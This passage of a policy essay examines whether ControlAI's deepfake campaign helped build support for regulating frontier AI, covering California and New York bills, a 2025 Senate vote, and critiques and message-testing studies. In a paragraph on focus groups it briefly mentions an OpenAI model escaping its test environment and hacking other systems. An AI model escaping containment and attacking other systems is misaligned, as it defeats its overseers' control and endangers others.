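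Besides signing, Lake was due to open the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on 19 November 2026 (Davies 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate for 26 October, so the debate was probably postponed.

Only ten of the 44 MPs on the superintelligence list had signed the deepfake statement, but Sobel and Lake were both among them. This fits the idea that the first campaign found people who would later lead the second. However, these are only two cases, and the briefings on extinction risk may have persuaded them instead. In an article about his bill, Sobel presents superintelligence as a threat to national security, an argument that does not depend on deepfakes.

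### Actors and feminists for a frontier safety bill

In the United States, two partners in the deepfake coalition, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women (NOW), moved on to frontier AI within months. In September 2024, both wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California to ask him to sign SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them if a model caused a disaster.

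The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* describes the letters. SAG-AFTRA wrote about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It said it was interested in the bill because some of its members had been victims of deepfake pornography or had their likenesses stolen, and called the bill "a measured first step" towards protecting them and the public. NOW argued that the disasters experts warned of would most harm vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, said she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

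These letters are the clearest case of allies moving on as the first-step argument predicts, because the union used its experience of deepfakes as a reason to regulate catastrophic risk. But the union had been fighting AI since its 2023 strike, before the deepfake coalition existed, so the same worry about AI companies could have brought it into both campaigns. The service workers' union SEIU also supported SB 1047, although it had no actors' faces and voices to protect.

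Newsom first signed two narrower bills for actors, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters on 17 September. They cover digital replicas, meaning AI copies of a performer. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires a contract to describe how a studio will use a replica, and the other requires the consent of a dead performer's estate. He also signed laws against deepfakes in political advertising. In a letter a week later, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians thanked him for those laws and asked him to sign SB 1047 too, arguing that it was about "protecting everyone". The leaders of SAG-AFTRA signed the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024).

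On 29 September Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it singled out the largest models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether models were used in high-risk settings. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. Given this opposition, Newsom might have vetoed it whether or not he had signed the laws protecting actors from digital replicas. But signing those laws had carried little political risk, and it let him reject SB 1047 without looking indifferent to people harmed by AI.

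### The state laws that passed

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a considerably weaker bill also by Wiener. It requires safety plans and incident reports, protects whistleblowers, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and liability for disasters.

It is unclear whether SAG-AFTRA and NOW campaigned for SB 53 as they had for SB 1047. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reports that several groups, including Tech Oversight California and the Center for Digital Democracy, wrote to the governor in support of SB 53. An ally may join a frontier campaign once and then return to its own concerns, and SAG-AFTRA did pursue laws closer to its members' work that year. In March 2025 it announced that it was sponsoring a bill to reveal which copyrighted works developers had used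 for training. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reports that the union welcomed another law on performers' likenesses in October.

Encode, the student movement in the deepfake coalition (then called Encode Justice), stayed with frontier AI for longer. It co-sponsored California's SB 1047 and SB 53, helping to develop and promote the bills from outside the legislature, and it supported New York's RAISE Act. But Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the month the deepfake coalition launched. Encode was therefore working on frontier AI and deepfakes at the same time, and its record does not show that one led to the other.

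Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans. It also gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Earlier that month she had signed two laws that performers wanted, one on synthetic performers in advertisements and one on the likenesses of the dead. California and New York both passed protections for performers and a frontier law in 2025, so the narrower laws did not leave either governor unwilling to regulate AI further. This makes Newsom's choices in 2024 look less like a general pattern.

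### The Senate vote of July 2025

SB 53 and the RAISE Act might never have taken effect if Congress had blocked state AI laws first. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate's version made federal broadband money conditional on states complying. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

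Concern for children and performers played a large part in this result. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, represented Tennessee, which had a powerful music industry and a 2024 law against AI voice cloning. Two days before the vote, she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the measure's main supporter in the Senate. The block would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on child safety and personal likeness, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. Child-safety groups and others objected that this condition would make the exemptions worthless. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in trying to remove the whole measure.

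The final margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Many Republicans also had a reason unrelated to children or performers, since governors and state attorneys general from their own party did not want the federal government to take away their powers. Still, the compromise collapsed because Blackburn decided it did not protect the groups she cared about.

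Her decision left California and New York free to enact their frontier laws, which they did within six months. But she had been willing to accept a deal that exempted laws protecting children and performers but not laws on catastrophic risk. If the exemption had been more convincing, the compromise might have held, and the two states would have had to choose between federal money and their frontier laws. The White House again tried to satisfy the same groups separately in June 2026, when it offered the NO FAKES Act together with a three-year block on state regulation.

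Support for deepfake legislation also did not reliably make a senator an ally of state regulation. Blackburn and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, were both original sponsors of the NO FAKES Act, but Tillis cast the only vote to keep the block on state AI laws.

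## Objections from AI safety strategists and AI ethics advocates

Some of the sharpest criticism of the deepfake campaign comes from people who fear superintelligence as much as ControlAI does. In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's Direct Institutional Plan, published an essay accusing the AI safety community of spending a decade finding reasons not to talk about extinction. He included ControlAI's own early campaigns in this criticism.

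### Whether the campaign wasted effort

Alfour says most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or of scientists' warnings about it. Campaigners have to get lawmakers' attention, inform them, persuade them to care and then give them something to do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because people already care about staying alive. By this reasoning, campaigners who choose a more palatable subject avoid a difficulty that hardly exists and teach lawmakers nothing about extinction risk. Alfour calls the habit of inventing respectable alternatives to plain speech "the Spectre", and blames it for diverting money and talent.

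Alfour says ControlAI had the same habit. It ran short campaigns on the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise", and then raised the money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence. He says that campaign began with traditional methods, whose results were unclear, and improved when staff started briefing lawmakers directly. His remark about unclear results refers only to the superintelligence campaign, but in the comments under his essay he confirmed that he was also arguing against more campaigns like the one on deepfakes.

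Alfour knows the campaign from the inside, but he was promoting his own plan. Conditions had also changed by the time the briefings began, which weakens his comparison. The 2024 election had brought in more than 300 new MPs and a government that had promised binding rules on the most powerful AI. AI systems had become more capable, and ControlAI had more money and practice. Direct briefings might have failed in January 2024, but they might also have worked, since most British adults in ControlAI's own poll already wanted a treaty on smarter-than-human AI.

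The direct warning about superintelligence didn't collect signatures faster either. It gained about eight legislators a month, while the deepfake statement gained roughly ten. Alfour can fairly reply that a signature under a warning about extinction helps his cause more. But he doesn't explain what persuaded donors to fund the superintelligence campaign. If the deepfake campaign helped to raise that money, it did serve the larger cause, in a way that Leahy didn't mention when arguing for starting with deepfakes.

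PauseAI, a group that organises protests for a halt to advanced AI development, has tried more directly to move people from one concern to the other. One organiser expected recruits to behave like people who become vegan for the environment and later accept the moral case. The organiser got PauseAI's material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now wants every action to put extinction first, even a protest about a narrower issue, such as a company breaking its safety commitments.

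This experience counts against the idea that allies will come to support regulation of catastrophic AI risk on their own. But PauseAI asked artists to join a campaign for a general pause, whereas the deepfake coalition offered its partners a law they already wanted. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined the coalition on those terms and was supporting a frontier safety bill seven months later.

### Whether one worry about AI crowds out another

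The dilution objection also has a psychological version, which is that people who hear a lot about deepfakes have less concern left for extinction. The best available experiments tested the reverse claim, made by AI ethics advocates, that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They took place in February, May and June 2024, coincidentally during ControlAI's campaign on deepfakes. The first and third samples were American (3,000 and 4,800 people), and the second was half American and half British (3,000). Participants read five news headlines with short summaries, all on one topic: extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable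 AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

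These results are good evidence against the ethics complaint as a claim about what ordinary readers worry about. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by a writer concerned about extinction, treats them as conclusive. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that they don't show how institutions divide funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister can pursue only a few bills, even if voters can worry about many things at once.

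The experiments could also have tested whether deepfake campaigns reduce concern about extinction, because one group read only about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi chart that group's ratings of existential risk, but their article reports regression results only for the extinction headlines. Their data are public, so another researcher could calculate the effect of reading about present harms.

Later research has mostly compared which messages make people want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers, who work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation, conclude that campaigners should mobilise people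 around everyday concerns and use the pressure to win broader rules on AI. This resembles the argument for starting with deepfakes, although deepfakes were not among the study's six themes. The method also can't show whether concern about one issue crowds out concern about another, because participants had to choose between messages.

A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, produced a similar ranking. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, the trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. As the essay describes it, the trial compared harms but did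 not track whether concern about one led people to concern about another.

The closest thing to a test of the full sequence is a set of focus groups from July and August 2026, in which a consultancy played messages to conservative and liberal Americans and recorded their reactions with dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with men and women of both ideologies. It moved from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then to catastrophe. This supports beginning with familiar harms in a message that goes on to name the catastrophe, whereas ControlAI's deepfake statement stopped at the first step. Focus groups are also small, and the finding doesn't show that the same points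 in another order would have worked less well.

Polls over time might reveal crowding out, but accounts of their results conflict. The essay reports that a Seismic survey found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Seismic's 2025 survey among others, report that this concern has held steady at about 60%.

A lawmaker who has agreed to a 45-minute briefing is a different audience from a stranger reading a slogan, which helps explain why the message tests and Alfour's results seem to conflict. The founder who wrote the essay accepts this distinction and praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, but argues that extinction is the wrong subject for building public pressure.

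The essay's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. Molly Russell was a British teenager whose death a coroner attributed partly to harmful online content, and her father's campaign drew attention to how companies design their platforms. The resulting law covered far more than the content that had harmed her, and ministers have kept extending it, most recently to AI chatbots. It is a good example of one visible harm leading to broad regulation, but each extension dealt with another harm to people using online services. A law against building superintelligence would have to restrict companies before any user was harmed, so the precedent only partly supports the essay's argument.

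### Whether the campaign was honest

In a comment on Alfour's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, called the deepfake campaign misleading. He said it greatly exaggerated the problem, cherry-picked its statistics and relied on mood instead of argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because he doubted that its staff thought deepfakes were so terrible and suspected that they mainly wanted to slow AI down. If AI posed no extinction risk, he said, regulating it substantially to prevent deepfakes would be a really bad idea and would clearly do more harm than good. The critic who had looked up five MPs' records on AI, also commenting, was glad that ControlAI had dropped the subject, and said that campaigns on current issues often lead people into dishonest scaremongering.

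Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He pointed out that its main page did argue, in language meant for the public, that deepfakes make fraud and identity theft much easier, that anyone can make one from a single photo or ten seconds of speech, and that people who never appear in public are vulnerable too. The policy report made the fuller case. Above all, he said, most people find it abhorrent to make pornography of someone without their consent and see stopping it as a moral priority, especially if they have never heard of extinction risk. He asked Habryka which parts of the text exaggerated the problem and by how much. He also invited him to set out the cost-benefit case, which Habryka had never sent him.

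Habryka is right that the statistics were exaggerated, since the evidence doesn't support the growth rates that the campaign repeated for sexual deepfakes and fraud. But the harm to victims can be serious whatever the growth rate, as it is for a girl whose classmates have circulated a fake nude of her.

Whether the benefits outweigh the burdens depends on the remedy. Punishing people who make sexual deepfakes places almost no burden on AI developers. Making every developer of an image or voice model liable, and restricting downloadable models, would burden them far more, and Habryka's objection is much stronger against those parts of the proposal. Still, the EU has since imposed duties on developers because of sexual images alone. Its legislators may have misjudged the burden, but their decision shows that people can sincerely support such rules without being concerned about extinction.

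ControlAI was open about its interest in superintelligence. Its October 2023 publicity was about AI destroying humanity, and Leahy explained the connection with deepfakes to TIME. But the statement that politicians signed left this out, and a busy MP might never have looked further. Alfour wrote in the same discussion that many people think it dishonest for someone who works on AI policy and believes in extinction risk not to make that belief abundantly clear. The deepfake statement fell short of this standard, even if everything in it was true. Alfour comes close to conceding this when he lists the campaign among ControlAI's encounters with the Spectre.

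ControlAI could have wanted a ban both because deepfakes hurt people and because it hoped for a useful precedent, so leaving out the second motive wouldn't make the first insincere. Parts of its proposal, such as criminal penalties for individual makers and a right for victims to sue them, would do nothing to restrain superintelligence, which suggests that its concern about deepfakes was real. The group left the issue in June 2024, which suggests that this concern was the weaker motive. Habryka offered his view of the motive as a guess, and the available evidence doesn't establish bad faith.

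### Could a deepfake itself cause a catastrophe?

Campaigners would have less of a second motive to disclose if deepfakes were themselves a catastrophic risk. Hamza Chaudhry, a US policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, argued that they are in an April 2024 article in The Hill, headlined *Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe*. The institute summarises the article as a warning that deepfakes can destabilise democracy and national security.

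Deepfakes would most plausibly cause a catastrophe by deceiving a government during a military crisis, when leaders have only minutes to decide. In March 2022, hackers posted a crude fake video on a news website that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Zelensky quickly rebutted it and the army fought on. Forgeries have improved greatly since then, but a government that sees an alarming video can also check its radar and satellites and contact the other side's officials, so a deepfake is more likely to worsen a crisis than to start a war on its own.

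The ban would also do little about this danger. A hostile intelligence service could build its own model or use one it had already downloaded, and it would not fear a negligence claim. Governments would gain more from secure ways to authenticate orders and official statements. Even a deepfake that started a war would be a case of people misusing AI, so it would give legislators no particular reason to regulate systems that might escape human control.

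### Whether the campaign used its victims

AI ethics researchers have a longer-standing quarrel with groups that focus on extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter within days. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argued that the harms of AI are already here and result from the acts of people and companies. It called on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

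Mitchell added that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. An editorial in *Nature* that year similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers the editorial.

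All of these criticisms came before the deepfake campaign, so they are general objections rather than responses to it. In one respect the campaign did what the critics asked, by putting a present harm first and holding companies responsible for it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the four authors supporting the pause letter's calls for watermarking and for records of where synthetic media comes from, though they felt the letter's fearmongering had overshadowed these proposals. Miotti and Wasil, by contrast, thought watermarks inadequate, so the two sides might still have disagreed about the remedy.

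Even a campaign that puts present victims first can wrong them by using their injury mainly as a means to a different political goal. The victims give the campaign their stories and moral authority, but the organisers may put the larger goal ahead of the victims' needs if the two diverge.

The women's organisations in the coalition were experienced campaigners, and assuming that ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute fooled them would be condescending. The institute's pause letter had made news around the world a year earlier. Its president, Max Tegmark, interviewed Christian Nunes of the National Organization for Women about how deepfakes affect women, and her organisation later backed a bill on catastrophic risk. The AI ethics researcher Joy Buolamwini signed the open letter on deepfakes even though it opened with experts' fears for humanity. It is less clear what the organisers told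 each partner about their longer-term aims. Even if an organisation consented, an individual victim might not want campaigners to use her case.

In a fair alliance, the organisers would at least tell partners and signatories about the larger goal before they join. Partners could easily have learned of it, but ControlAI's statement for politicians did not mention it.

The alliance should also pursue what victims need, including measures that do nothing to help regulate catastrophic AI risk. Criminal penalties and a right to sue meet some of those needs. But someone whose fake images are already online needs them removed quickly, and none of the duties that Miotti and Wasil proposed applies to the platforms where the images circulate. Congress addressed that need with its 48-hour removal rule. A group with ControlAI's priorities could easily neglect such a rule because it offers no precedent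 for regulating frontier AI.

ControlAI's record is weakest on staying with its partners. It closed its campaign after about six months, before Britain made creating sexual deepfakes of adults a crime and long before the Grok scandal. The wider coalition continued, which limited the damage. A small group may reasonably change its priorities, but if partners joined to help deepfake victims, it should warn them that it may leave.

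Campaigners can avoid much of this by stating all their aims together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from 2026, combines protection for children, legal responsibility for AI companies and a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In a poll published with it, 73% of respondents supported protecting children from AI designed to create emotional dependency, 72% supported making companies legally responsible for harms, and 69% supported the prohibition. The poll contrasted human control with speed and minimal regulation, which probably raised all three figures. The prohibition was still only slightly less popular than the other two measures, which suggests campaigners would lose little public support by naming it from the start.
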